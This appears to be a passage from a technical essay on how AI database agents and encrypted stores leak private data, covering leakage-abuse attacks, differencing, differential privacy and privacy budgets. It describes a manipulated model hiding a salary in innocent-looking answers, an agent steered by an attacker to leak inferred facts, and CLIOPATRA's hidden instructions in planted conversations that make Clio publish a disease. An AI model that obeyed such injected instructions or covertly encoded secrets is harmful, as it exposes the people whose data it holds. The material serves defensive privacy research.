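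Models have become much more capable since then, but justifying the trust is the harder problem. Schneier suggests that both sides could test the model extensively beforehand. Such tests can show that it is usually fair, but they cannot rule out a planted instruction that nobody thought to test for. The parties also need to know that the host runs the agreed model and deletes the data. An enclave can help with this, although it is vulnerable to the hardware attacks already described.

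Limiting the output reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. Suppose the model may answer only with one of the five employees' names. Three answers in a row can form 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, enough to assign a different one to each of the 101 possible salaries in whole thousands from 50,000 to 150,000. A manipulated model could therefore reveal Charlie's exact salary in three innocent-looking answers, even if it forgot everything between questions. The employer would also have to limit the number of questions.

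### A test that would settle the point

Neither the judgements on the SQL agent nor MaskSQL's scores show how much worse a current agent does when it cannot see the data. To measure this, researchers could put the same questions to the same model under four conditions. In the first, the agent would receive only the column headings. In the second, it would also have an invented database for practice, and in the third, it would also get feedback that had passed the permission checks. In the fourth, it would see every result in full.

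The questions should include lookups, multi-step analyses, and judgements about free text, each scored separately. For free text, the agent without access to the data could use columns extracted in advance. The researchers should also count wrong answers separately from cases where the agent admits it cannot answer, because an agent that cannot see that a result is empty may report it as a fact.

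The test would need more questions than MaskSQL's 300. At about 75% accuracy, chance can move a score on 300 questions by roughly five points in either direction. With 2,000 questions, the margin is about two points. Using the same questions in every condition makes the comparison more precise.

If an agent that cannot see the data scores within a few points of one that can on analyses that take several steps, an employer has little reason to let any agent read the payroll. If the gap is large and practice data and checked feedback do not close it, analysts' agents would need plaintext, and their employers would have to rely on wrappers and labels to keep it from leaking.

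## What an observer learns from the pattern of queries

Even if an agent never reads a salary, the host can see which rows it fetches. If the agent fetches Charlie's row five times on the day the managers discuss redundancies, the host may guess why, even though every entry in the row is encrypted. Designers of fast encrypted databases accept some leakage of this kind in exchange for speed. Cryptographers have argued since about 2012 over whether this trade-off is worthwhile, and much of the disagreement is over how much an attacker must already know before the leakage becomes useful.

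### What leaks, and to whom

Deterministic encryption reveals which entries have the same value (equality leakage). Order-preserving encryption also reveals which of two values is larger (order leakage). A thief who copies the disk gets this information without seeing any queries.

Other leakage appears only when somebody searches. *Generic Attacks on Secure Outsourced Databases* (Kellaris, Kollios and colleagues, 2016) defines the access pattern as which encrypted records a query returns, and the volume as how many it returns. The search pattern shows whether somebody has made the same query before. Repeated queries give information away even when the access pattern is hidden, according to research cited in *Improved Leakage Abuse Attacks in Searchable Symmetric Encryption with eBPF Monitoring* (2026).

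| Leakage | Example from the payroll | Who can see it when an agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Two people have the same job title | The host, or a thief with the disk |
| Order | Charlie earns more than Alice | The host, or a thief with the disk |
| Search pattern | Someone has repeated yesterday's search | The host and the tool provider |
| Access pattern | The search returned the third and fourth rows | The host, and often the tool provider |
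| Volume | The search returned two rows | The host, the tool provider and relaying agents |

The tool provider is the company that runs a tool the agent calls, such as a connector to the database. It handles the queries and results, so it can see almost as much as the host. An agent that relays encrypted messages sees only their size and timing. An agent probably leaks more than a person with the same question, because it often tries several queries before it answers.

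### Matching frequencies in a column of job titles

Suppose the company has grown to 100 people and encrypts their job titles deterministically, so that the host can find all the engineers quickly. The host sees five different ciphertexts and counts them. It also has a published survey of similar companies, and it puts both lists in order of size:

| Ciphertext | Rows | Title at the same rank in the survey | Share in the survey |
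|---|---|---|---|
| 8f | 48 | Engineer | 50% |
| 2c | 27 | Salesperson | 25% |
| d1 | 15 | Support | 14% |
| 70 | 9 | Manager | 10% |
| b4 | 1 | Chief executive | 1% |

If the company resembles the survey, the host now knows everybody's job title without the key. The match is only a statistical guess, so if this company had more managers than support staff, the host would mix up the two titles. The guesses get better with more rows and worse with more distinct values. Exact salaries are harder to match than job titles because many salaries occur only once.

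### Hospital records

Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015), in *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, showed how well such matching works on real data. They simulated CryptDB-style databases after a period of normal use, when the server has removed the outer layers of encryption from the columns it needs to search or sort. The data came from the 200 largest hospitals in a 2009 national sample, each with roughly 13,000 to 122,000 patients. For prior knowledge, they used hospital records that Texas had published for 2008, and they did not observe any queries.

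| Encryption | What they recovered | Share of patients | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Risk of death, and whether the patient died | 100% | At least 99% |
| Deterministic | Severity of disease | 100% | At least 51% |
| Order-preserving, without the Texas data | Month of admission and risk of death | 100% | At least 90% |
| Order-preserving, with the Texas data | Age, length of stay and four other attributes | At least 80% | At least 95% |

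The third row follows from order alone. If a hospital admits patients in every month of the year, its 12 distinct ciphertexts, once sorted, must stand for January to December. The fourth row also uses frequency. A value larger than 90% of the column probably corresponds to a value larger than 90% of the Texas data. The same reasoning would work on salaries, since wage surveys are easy to find.

Some of these columns were easy to attack because risk of death has only four levels and large hospitals resemble one another. Naveed and colleagues expected personnel databases to be at least as vulnerable but did not test any.

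*Row over lab work versus real-world installations* (Leyden, 2015) reported that the developers of the encrypted databases objected that the attacked systems did not match the recommended set-ups. CryptDB lets an owner mark a column so that the server never removes its randomised layer, but the owner then has to download and decrypt the column to search or sort it. The objection is fair for careful customers, but they give up the server-side searching and sorting that made the product attractive.

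Strongly encrypting only the salary column may not be enough either, because other columns help predict salaries. In *The Tao of Inference in Privacy-Protected Databases*, Bindschaedler, Grubbs and colleagues (2018) inferred strongly encrypted incomes and medical diagnoses. When their method predicted that a hospital patient had a mental health or substance abuse condition, it was right 97% of the time.

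### Searches for words

With searchable encryption, the stored data doesn't reveal which values are equal or how they are ordered, so an attacker has to watch the searches. *Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Searchable Encryption* (Cash, Grubbs and colleagues, 2015) studied what a server could learn if it already knew some of the documents. Suppose it has a copy of the company's emails and counts how many contain each word. If "redundancy" is the only word that appears in exactly 214 emails, an encrypted search that returns 214 emails must be for "redundancy". The server can then identify other searches by counting how many of those 214 emails they also return.

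This attack works well when the server knows every email. *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz, 2020) examined cases where it knows fewer. The original attack recovered 40% of searches when the server knew 80% of the emails, but none when it knew 75%. An improved version needed the server to know 75% of the emails to recover 40% of searches. The original attack recovered no searches for words that appeared in fewer than 20 emails, even when the server knew every email. Blackstone and colleagues asked how an attacker would learn three-quarters of a collection that its owner had encrypted before uploading, and they called the attack mostly of theoretical interest.

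They then built stronger attacks. In tests on emails from the energy company Enron, two of these recovered at least a fifth of the searches for common words when the server could read only 5% of the emails. The attacks were much less successful on rare words. They concluded that, under practical assumptions, the danger was limited to searches for common words in systems that reveal both which documents match and how large they are.

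A payroll is at greater risk than an email archive. Alice is entitled to know two of the five salaries, so an attacker who gets her help starts with 40% of the data. Many public employers also publish pay scales.

An attacker who can add documents to the database can identify a search without prior knowledge of the other documents. Blackstone and colleagues found that adding between 4 and 16 kilobytes of chosen text was enough to identify a targeted search. An attacker is unlikely to manage this in a closed filing system, but can do it easily when an agent searches support tickets or incoming mail, where strangers can write whatever they like.

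These tests used artificial searches because real ones are hard to obtain. In 2022 Seny Kamara and colleagues published LEAKER, a tool that runs the main attacks on several collections, some of which include real people's searches. The results varied widely between collections, and some attacks worked in settings that earlier tests had suggested were safe. The 2020 criticism therefore holds for particular attacks, but it does not show that the leakage is harmless.

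### Searches for ranges

Range searches such as "who earns between 70,000 and 90,000?" can reveal encrypted data to a server operator who starts with no knowledge of it. Kellaris and colleagues assumed that people choose uniformly at random from all possible ranges, so a value near the middle falls within more ranges than a value near either end. With three possible salaries, for instance, the middle one falls within four of the six possible ranges, and the lowest and highest within three each. By counting how often each encrypted row is returned, and which rows are returned together, the operator can work out where each row lies on the scale, but not which end of the scale is the top.

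The attack needs about *N*⁴ queries, where *N* is the number of possible values. For the 101 whole thousands from 50,000 to 150,000, that is about 104 million queries, or 285 years at 1,000 a day. Kellaris and colleagues also described an attack that uses only the number of rows returned. It recovered the data in all 6,786 of their test databases, which they made from hospital records. They simulated the queries when collecting them would have taken over an hour. They also proved that for some databases, no attack of this kind can succeed with significantly fewer than *N*⁴ queries.

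That limit applies to the worst case. If every possible salary occurs in the data, later attacks that use the access pattern need only about *N* log *N* random queries, which is several hundred for 101 salaries. *Pump Up the Volume* (2018) dropped the assumptions about the data and the choice of queries. Its main attack uses only volumes and finds how many people earn each salary, but not which people. It generally works when there are more than *N*²/2 records, or about 5,100 people for 101 possible salaries, so it would work on a company of 10,000 but probably not on one of 100.

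Volume attacks work even against fully homomorphic encryption if the server returns only the matching rows. They fail if the server always returns the same number of entries, as it must when it filters under encryption.

### MongoDB and newer attacks

MongoDB designed Queryable Encryption to protect data from a thief who copies the machine once, but not from a host who watches queries. In 2023 Zichen Gui, Kenneth Paterson and Tianxin Tang published an analysis of the single-copy case. They found that the copy includes logs with enough traces of past operations for an attacker with good statistics about the data to infer encrypted information. MongoDB acknowledges in its current documentation that a copy reveals some information about past operations.

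Researchers have since attacked more complex searches. *S-Leak* (2025) describes an attack on searches that combine several conditions, using what the server learns from the condition it looks up first. *Leakage-abuse Attack Against Substring-SSE with Partially Known Dataset* (2025) describes an attack on searches for part of a word. MongoDB has since made its own form of this search generally available. Each additional kind of search lets the server observe more, so an employer should enable only the kinds its agents use.

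### Encrypting the meaning of a text

An agent that searches performance reviews by meaning relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent passages of text. Storing them unencrypted is risky because software can often reconstruct the text from its embedding. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ppRAG, a system that disguises the numbers but lets the host see which passages are closest to a question.

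The owner multiplies each list by a secret scale *s* and adds a random error. The error is at most 3/8 of *sβ* for a stored passage and 1/8 of *sβ* for a question, where *β* is a tolerance the owner chooses. The distance between a question and a passage is therefore wrong by at most half of *sβ*. If two passages differ by more than *β* in their distance from the question, the host still ranks them correctly. The distance between two stored passages can be wrong by as much as 3/4 of *sβ*, so the host can tell less accurately how the passages relate to one another.

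This is much faster than homomorphic encryption, encrypting 2,339 embeddings a second compared with 250 to 300 in an earlier partially homomorphic system. It also makes the original text much harder to reconstruct. A standard score for how closely the reconstruction matches the original fell from 83.0 to 12.4 out of 100. But about half of the words still matched, which in a review may be enough to embarrass somebody.

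The secret scale *s* adds little protection. Embeddings often have a length of 1, in which case the length of the disguised lists reveals *s*. Only the error then hides the text, and it is at most 7.5% of the length at the tested setting of *β* = 0.2.

ppRAG also adds noise to each question to stop the host from recognising repeated ones. Because of the noise, the user has to fetch extra passages to be sure of getting the right ones. To get the best five out of 100,000 passages, the user must fetch between 58 and 982, depending on the amount of noise and the length of the embeddings.

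The host still sees which passages it returns. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack called SAGE that uses only this information from the searches. Passages on the same subject tend to come back together, so the host can sort them into groups. If it knows the subject of a few passages, it can then guess the subject of the rest. For example, if Alice's and Dana's reviews keep appearing in the same results and the host knows that Alice's mentions sick leave, it may conclude that Dana's does too.

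SAGE watched 2,000 searches that each returned 100 records, and it knew the correct category of 1% of the records. The last column shows the result when the search ran on embeddings under an earlier form of distance-preserving encryption:

| Data | Categories | Always guessing the commonest | SAGE, exact search | SAGE, encrypted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4 | 45.1% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
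| Questions from Yahoo Answers | 10 | 31.8% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| Medical exam questions | 21 | 9.6% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Images | 100 | 5.3% | 27.8% | 27.1% |

The encryption made almost no difference because it hides the numbers but leaves the results visible. On the news articles, 100 searches were enough for 80.0% accuracy. With only the frequency of each category to work from, SAGE did worse on the last two collections than always guessing the most common category. SAGE recovers only broad subjects, not the text.

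Zhang and colleagues did not test ppRAG itself. Its noisy questions might blur the groups, but each passage keeps the same identity across searches, which SAGE depends on. The attack became much weaker when the researchers assumed that the host could not link records between batches of searches.

### Padding, private retrieval and oblivious RAM

Padding hides the volume by adding dummy rows to each result. If the server rounds every result up to the next power of two, a search that matches five rows returns eight. No result quite doubles in size, but the host still learns the approximate volume. Hiding the volume completely requires padding every result to the size of the largest one. In a company of 10,000 people with 4,800 engineers, a search for the chief executive would also have to return 4,800 rows.

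Private information retrieval hides which row somebody wants. Its simplest version uses two servers that both hold the payroll and do not share the requests they receive. To fetch Bob's salary, Alice's software picks a random set of people, say Alice and Charlie, and asks the first server for their total, which is 210,000. It asks the second server for the total of the same set with Bob added, which is 280,000. The difference is Bob's salary, 70,000. If Bob is already in the random set, the software leaves him out of the second request. Each server receives only a random set of names. A similar method combines ciphertexts instead of salaries, so the servers cannot read the data.

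With a single server, Alice's software can send an encrypted 1 for Bob's row and an encrypted 0 for every other row. The server multiplies each row by its encrypted number and adds the results, all under encryption. In this basic form, the server must process every row for every question, but newer schemes reduce this work by preparing in advance. The employer still needs separate permissions to stop Alice from fetching Charlie's row.

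Oblivious RAM hides the access pattern by moving the data after each use. In Path ORAM, a well-known design from 2013, the server stores encrypted rows in a tree, and the owner's software assigns each row to a random branch:

1. To read a row, the software fetches everything on that row's branch, from the root of the tree to the tip.
2. It decrypts the entries, takes the one it needs and assigns that row to a new random branch.
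3. It encrypts everything again with fresh randomness and writes it back, moving rows as far down the tree as their assigned branches allow.

The software requests a random branch of the tree from the server each time, even if it reads the same row twice. For a million rows, a branch has about 20 levels with four places each, so reading one row means fetching about 80 entries and writing 80 back. In 2018 Kasper Green Larsen and Jesper Buus Nielsen proved that if the server only stores and returns data, any oblivious RAM must move an amount of data per access that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rows. Going from a thousand rows to a million therefore about doubles the data moved per access.

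Oblivious RAM does not hide how many rows a query fetches, so the volume attacks of Kellaris et al. and Blackstone et al. still work against it unless the owner adds padding.

A payroll database can do without most of this machinery. Ten thousand encrypted salaries take up well under a megabyte, so the employer's own software can download the whole column for every question and pick out what it needs. The host then learns only the time of each question. The trade-off between speed and leakage matters for databases that are too large to download each time, such as hospital records or a company's email.

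### Searches that leave the company

None of these remedies helps when the agent sends readable queries to an outside service, such as a web search engine. *MosaicLeaks*, by researchers at ServiceNow and several universities, contains 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to alternate between private company documents and the web. In one example, the agent searches the web twice for the growth in a supermarket's online traffic in 2020. It finds the answer, 15%, in a private document and includes that number in its next web search. An observer who sees all three searches can work out that traffic grew by 15%, although that fact does not appear in any single search.

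A second language model plays the observer and sees only the web searches. A run counts as intent leakage if a judge scores the observer's guesses at the agent's research questions above 4 out of 5. The two more serious grades are answer leakage, when the observer answers a private question correctly, and full-information leakage, when it states a private fact unprompted. The headline rate counts runs in which the observer got at least a partial match on either of these two. The researchers tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after two kinds of training:

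| Version of the model | Tasks fully solved | Runs that leaked | Web searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained to solve tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training the agent only for success made it search more and leak more. Training it for privacy as well removed most of the leakage, and the agent still solved almost as many tasks. It learned to leave out revealing details, and the share of its searches that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%. Instructing the original model to be careful reduced leakage only to 25.5%, mainly by making it search less.

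The 6.5% figure depends on how capable the observer is. When Claude Opus 4.7 played the observer on 100 of the tasks, it found leaks in 14.3% of the privacy-trained model's runs, compared with 7.3% for the usual observer on the same tasks. Today's models would probably find more. But the observer saw every search in order and separate from anyone else's, which a real search company might not.

A fixed software filter that removed every name from the searches, combined with the privacy training, cut leakage to 1.1%, but the agent then solved only 52.6% of the tasks. A company with very private documents could instead keep its own copy of the outside sources it uses most, so that the agent can search them without sending queries outside the company.

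### Testing the attacks on real agents' queries

Most of these attacks ran on artificial queries, and even LEAKER's real queries came from people, not agents. Agents may be easier to attack because they retry failed searches and often send several related queries in a row, but they may be harder to attack if they phrase the same question differently each time or fetch more rows than they need.

To measure how much a host could learn from an agent's queries, companies that already use database agents could record what the host would see, including the query tokens, the rows returned, the number of rows and the timing. Researchers could then run the published attacks on these logs, assuming that the attacker knows none, 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. They should report results for common and rare values separately and compare them with results for people's queries to the same database. The logs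 are themselves sensitive, so the tests would have to run inside each company.

If the attacks recover almost nothing when the attacker knows 5% of the data, fast searchable encryption is a reasonable choice for large databases. If they recover a substantial share, owners who distrust their host should accept the overhead of oblivious RAM with padding, or keep the database on their own machines.

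## What permitted answers reveal when they are combined

The asker reads the answers even if the host learns nothing from the queries. Anyone who receives a correct answer can work out whatever follows from it, however well the employer encrypted the data, so all four designs have this problem.

Suppose the database agent tells Evan that the average of all five salaries is 85,000, and later that the average without Charlie is 76,250. The totals behind these averages are 425,000 and 305,000, so Charlie earns the difference, 120,000.

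This method is called differencing. It works on the agent's answers as it does on functional keys, though each answer looks harmless on its own. Lahjouji and Colaco call the resulting leak compositional leakage and consider it the kind that checks on individual steps address least. Agents make it more likely because they can request thousands of averages in a morning, when a person might request two.

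### Minimum group sizes and trackers

The employer can refuse to give statistics about small groups, but the limit would have to be very strict to help here, since Evan's two averages cover five people and four. The employer can also refuse groups that contain nearly everybody, so that nobody can subtract a large group from the whole. In 1979 Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that even using both limits rarely protects anyone.

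Their method uses a tracker, a permitted group that the asker combines with the person of interest. Take the company of 100 people, and suppose the database answers questions only about groups of 10 to 90. The asker knows Charlie's job title and start date, which is enough to write a description that fits nobody else. The tracker is the sales department:

| Group | People | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
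| In sales | 27 | 2,160,000 |
| Not in sales | 73 | 6,205,000 |
| In sales, or fits Charlie's description | 28 | 2,280,000 |
| Not in sales, or fits Charlie's description | 73 | 6,205,000 |

The top two totals add up to 8,365,000, the pay of the whole company. The bottom two add up to 8,485,000 because they include Charlie's salary twice. The difference, 120,000, is his salary, and the asker can work it out without knowing his department.

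A group can serve as a tracker of this kind if the group and the rest of the database each contain at least twice the minimum number of people, which here means a group of 20 to 80. Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have such groups and that the groups are almost always easy to find. Raising the minimum above a quarter of the database rules them out, but then the employer could not publish an average for most departments. A related method with two trackers works for minimums of up to a third of the database.

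### Reconstruction from approximate answers

The employer could round the answers or add small errors to them. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors don't protect the data if someone can ask many questions.

In their model, each of *n* people has one secret bit, for example 1 for anyone who earns over 100,000 and 0 for everyone else. The asker can name any group and ask how many of its members have a 1. The database may give a count that is off by up to *E*.

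If the asker can ask about every possible group, they can recover all but at most 4*E* of the bits. The asker looks for any list of bits that fits every answer to within *E*. At least one exists, since the true list fits. Suppose *m* people have a 0 on the asker's list but a true bit of 1. The true count for this group is *m*, and the count from the asker's list is 0. Both counts are within *E* of the database's answer, so *m* is at most 2*E*. By the same argument, at most 2*E* people have the opposite error, so the list has at most 4*E* errors in total. With 100 people and counts wrong by up to 5, the asker gets at least 80 bits right.

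Asking about every possible group drawn from 100 people would take 2^100 questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack. If *E* is much smaller than √*n*, asking about roughly *n*(log *n*)² randomly chosen groups is enough to recover nearly all the bits. The asker uses linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many inequalities, to assign each person a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers fit the answers. Rounding these numbers to 0 or 1 then gives the recovered bits.

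The proof shows that enough random questions will rule out every seriously wrong list. Suppose a list is wrong about *m* people. A random group contains about half of them, and even if errors in opposite directions partly cancel, the list's count for that group will typically be off by about √*m*/2. If *m* is a fixed share of a large *n*, and *E* is much smaller than √*n*, that is a bigger error than *E* allows, so the answers to many of the random questions will be inconsistent with the list.

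For 10,000 employees, √*n* is 100 and the attack takes roughly 1.8 million questions. A program could ask that many, though a person would not, and later attacks need only about *n* questions. In 2020 Aloni Cohen and Nissim reported that they had successfully run an attack of this kind against real data in a commercial query system, as part of its maker's bug-bounty programme.

### When a refusal answers the question

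The employer could instead keep a record of past answers and refuse any question that would expose somebody. Suppose no two people earn the same, and Evan has learned only that the highest salary among Bob, Charlie and Dana is 120,000. He then asks for the higher of Bob's and Dana's salaries. The true answer is 80,000. The software refuses to give it because it would reveal that Charlie earns 120,000.

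But if Bob or Dana earned 120,000, the answer would not have exposed anyone, so the software would have given it. Evan can therefore conclude from the refusal that Charlie earns 120,000.

In 2005 Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing. The software uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers to decide whether to refuse, without checking the true answer to the new question. Evan has the same information, so he could have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it. Here, any answer below 120,000 would expose Charlie, so the software refuses no matter what Bob and Dana earn. The check on combinations of functional keys already works this way, because it uses only the weights, not the salaries.

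This approach refuses many questions whose answers would be harmless. The order of questions also matters, because an early question can block a more useful one later. And a rule that forbids only exact disclosure would let Evan learn that Charlie earns between 119,000 and 121,000. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also proposed a stricter standard, which limits how much the answers may change the probability that a salary lies in any small range.

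Refusals also leak information when agents call tools. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries, under an attacker's influence, to read a salary record. An access check blocks the attempt, so the agent never receives the salary. But the agent can infer from the refusal that the record exists and is protected, and can later reveal this in a message to an outsider. Software that tracks labels on data does not catch the message because the message contains no labelled data.

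Chinaei's system, ARM, records each refusal and can block the next tool call because the refusal may have influenced it. In a test, ARM stopped all three attacks, while a simpler system that tracked only the immediate source of data stopped none. This is weak evidence, since Chinaei built each attack around a feature that only ARM had, and only one of the attacks involved a refusal. ARM may also block harmless calls that follow a refusal. Taken literally, the rule could leave the agent stuck, because each blocked call is a new refusal that affects the next call. ARM does not cover malicious users, so it would not stop Evan.

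### Adding noise to every answer

In differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, the software adds random noise to every answer so that no answer depends much on any one person. This means nobody has to predict which answers are dangerous.

Let *D* and *D*′ be two versions of the payroll that differ in one person's salary, and let *M* be the program that answers questions. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *O* of possible outputs,

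Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ.

A smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ allows for a small chance of failure, and it is zero in the payroll examples. With ε = 1, *e*^ε is about 2.7. If Evan thinks Charlie is equally likely to earn 60,000 or 120,000, an answer can move those odds to at most 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. This holds even if Evan knows everyone else's salary.

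For numerical answers, the usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's salary can change the true answer. Shifting the true answer by Δ changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e*^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has an average size of Δ/ε, and 95% of the time it is smaller than 3Δ/ε.

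Suppose the employer caps salaries at 200,000 for this calculation. One salary can change the average of five by up to 40,000, so with ε = 1 the noise has a scale of 40,000. The agent might report the average as 52,000 or 131,000 instead of 85,000, which is too inaccurate to be useful. With 5,000 people the scale is only 40, so the reported average is accurate enough for almost any purpose.

Noise also protects against differencing. Evan has to multiply an average by the number of people to get a total, which multiplies the noise too. The noise on a total therefore has a scale of 200,000 whatever the company's size, so subtracting one total from another reveals very little about a single salary.

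### Ten questions on one budget

Each further answer reveals a little more. If one answer satisfies the definition with ε₁ and another with ε₂, the two together satisfy it with ε₁ + ε₂, even if the asker chose the later question after seeing the earlier answer. The employer can therefore set a total ε, called the privacy budget, and subtract each answer's ε from it.

Ten questions at ε = 1 each add up to 10, and *e*^10 is about 22,000, so the guarantee would no longer mean much. To keep the total at 1, each of the ten can use only 0.1, which makes the noise ten times larger:

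| Questions sharing a total ε of 1 | Scale of the noise on an average of 5 people | Scale of the noise on an average of 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 40 |
| 10 | 400,000 | 400 |
| 100 | 4,000,000 | 4,000 |

The employer can make the budget last longer. The software can save each noisy answer and reuse it when somebody repeats the question, which uses no more of the budget. Questions about separate groups can share the same portion of the budget. The averages for all departments together use only as much as one average would, because each salary affects only one of them. For large numbers of questions, a more refined calculation gives a lower total. By simple addition, 1,000 questions that each use 0.01 add up to 10, but with a δ of one in a million the refined total is about 1.8.

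When the budget runs out, the software has to refuse all new questions. If each question uses a fixed amount of the budget, these refusals leak nothing, because they depend only on what people have asked before. Starting a new budget every year weakens the protection, because most people's salaries this year are close to last year's.

### Noise inside a functional key

An ordinary functional key gives an exact result, and five harmless-looking keys were enough to reveal the whole payroll. Two 2024 papers in the *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* combine functional encryption with noise.

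*Differentially Private Functional Encryption*, by Zalonis, Armknecht and Scheu-Hachtel, describes a scheme in which the authority that issues the keys hides a random number in each one. Someone with a key for the payroll total gets the total plus this number and cannot separate the two. The authority tracks the privacy budget but never sees the results.

Ordinary inner-product encryption can't add noise to an answer safely. The employer could encrypt an extra value of 1 alongside the five salaries and issue a key with the weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, ν), where ν is the noise. But the key holder normally knows the weights and could subtract ν. Zalonis and colleagues therefore require a scheme that hides the noise from the key holder. They show how to build one from any scheme that hides the whole function. They also present DiffPIPE, a faster scheme for weighted sums, which they tested on counting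 questions over medical data. They describe the work as basic research.

A key that contains one fixed random number adds the same noise every time, so using it repeatedly on one payroll reveals nothing new. But if the holder used it on two different payrolls and subtracted one result from the other, the noise would cancel, leaving the exact change in the total. The security definition for DiffPIPE covers only a single encrypted data set.

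In *Computational Differential Privacy for Encrypted Databases Supporting Linear Queries*, Alborch Escobar, Canard and colleagues consider an asker who colludes with the server and so also has the encrypted database. Earlier designs relied on this not happening. The privacy guarantee holds only against attackers with realistic computing power, since someone with unlimited power could break the encryption. The owner can still get exact answers from the same ciphertexts by using keys without noise. Alborch Escobar and colleagues tested the method on databases of up to a million entries and judged it almost as practical as the encryption it is built on.

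Both methods still need a budget. In an earlier version of their paper, Alborch Escobar and colleagues suggest that the owner can stop people from removing the noise on weighted sums by accepting only linearly independent questions. This prevents exact repeats but not a reconstruction attack. For example, in a company of 4,096 people, an asker can choose 4,096 linearly independent groups, nearly all containing half the staff. If the noise on each total has a scale of 200,000, most of it cancels when the asker combines the answers, and the typical error in an estimate of one person's salary is only about 9,000. A budget would prevent this, because 4,096 questions at ε = 1 each would use a total ε of 4,096.

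### Summaries of private conversations

Chatbot companies want to know what people use their products for, but conversations are text and can't be averaged like a column of salaries. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, groups similar conversations and has a language model summarise each group. It instructs its models to leave out personal details and discards small groups, but neither step formally guarantees privacy.

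Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a differentially private alternative from Google:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and an embedding model turns the summary into a list of numbers.
2. A differentially private method finds the centres of the groups, and each conversation joins the nearest centre.
3. The software adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small.
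4. A language model picks up to five words for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. The software counts these words with noise and keeps the most frequent.
5. A language model writes the published summary from those words alone, without seeing any conversation.

Nothing the model writes in the last step can weaken the guarantee, because processing a differentially private result causes no further privacy loss. The same is true of a database agent that receives only noisy statistics.

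The noise removes many topics. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics in summaries made without privacy protection also appeared in Urania's. The total ε in this table is the sum for the groups, their sizes, the word counts and the word list:

| Setting | Total ε | Share of topics kept |
|---|---|---|
| Noise switched off | – | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
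| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

When a language model compared summaries of the same conversation, it nonetheless chose Urania's at least 62% of the time. This is weak evidence that the summaries are good, since both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model rated them separately. The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so ε may be ten times as large for someone with ten conversations. Google has since used the method on real requests for images, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026).

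*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio. The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their disease. The attacker writes a fake conversation containing these details, so that Clio will group it with the target's, and submits it 49 times. If the target's conversation joins them, the group reaches the minimum size of 50. Hidden instructions in the fake conversations then make the models include the disease in the published summary. As with the tracker, the attacker meets the minimum group size by adding records that don't conceal the target's.

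With Qwen models running Clio, the attack extracted a disease from 65% of the invented medical conversations and was right 98.4% of the time. With Claude models, it extracted one from 17% and was always right. In a more realistic test with 100,000 conversations, where the attacker knew five symptoms, the rate for Claude models fell to 2%. Clio uses a language model to check summaries for private details, but this check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attack extracted a disease. Anthropic has pointed to an outside audit in which the testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers who insert conversations.

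Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a worst-case version of Urania in which the word list consisted of the possible diseases. At ε = 50, when the attack named a disease, it was right 58% to 100% of the time, depending on the models. At ε = 25, this fell to between 15% and 51%. In the same test against Clio, it was right 100% of the time. Both settings are so high that the formal guarantee is almost worthless, but the noise still made many of the attacker's conclusions wrong. They did not test Urania at the settings Liu and colleagues used, where the noise is much stronger.

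### Budgets for database agents

The software has to deduct from the budget for every query an agent issues, not just for its final answers. Lahjouji and Colaco describe keeping a budget over a whole session as an open problem. Work from 2026 solves parts of it.

*PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) converts documents into database tables and uses a language model to translate each question into SQL. Different correct queries for the same question can require very different amounts of noise. For example, to count the patients who received a drug from cardiologists, a query could use the prescriptions table, where one doctor may account for hundreds of entries, or the visits table, where each visit leads to only a few. PIMENTO searches for the correct query that needs the least noise. With its best model, it found that query for 75.3% of questions, compared with 49.1% when the same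 model simply wrote a query.

The choice of query could itself leak information about the data, so PIMENTO chooses it using an artificial copy of the database. This uses an ε of 1.6 once, and each answer uses another 1, so ten answers at these settings would use 11.6 in total. The differentially private part handles only counts, so Alice could use it to learn roughly how many people earn over 75,000 but not what the average is.

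Failed queries can also reveal information, so a privacy budget that counted only successful ones would underestimate what a database agent reveals. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes a system that fixes the number of calls to private data in advance and counts every call against the privacy budget, including retries and calls that return nothing. In one example, the system drafts four alternative prompts, with up to eight attempts for each at an ε of 0.025 per attempt. It reserves a total ε of 0.8 for these attempts, and choosing among the prompts uses additional ε.

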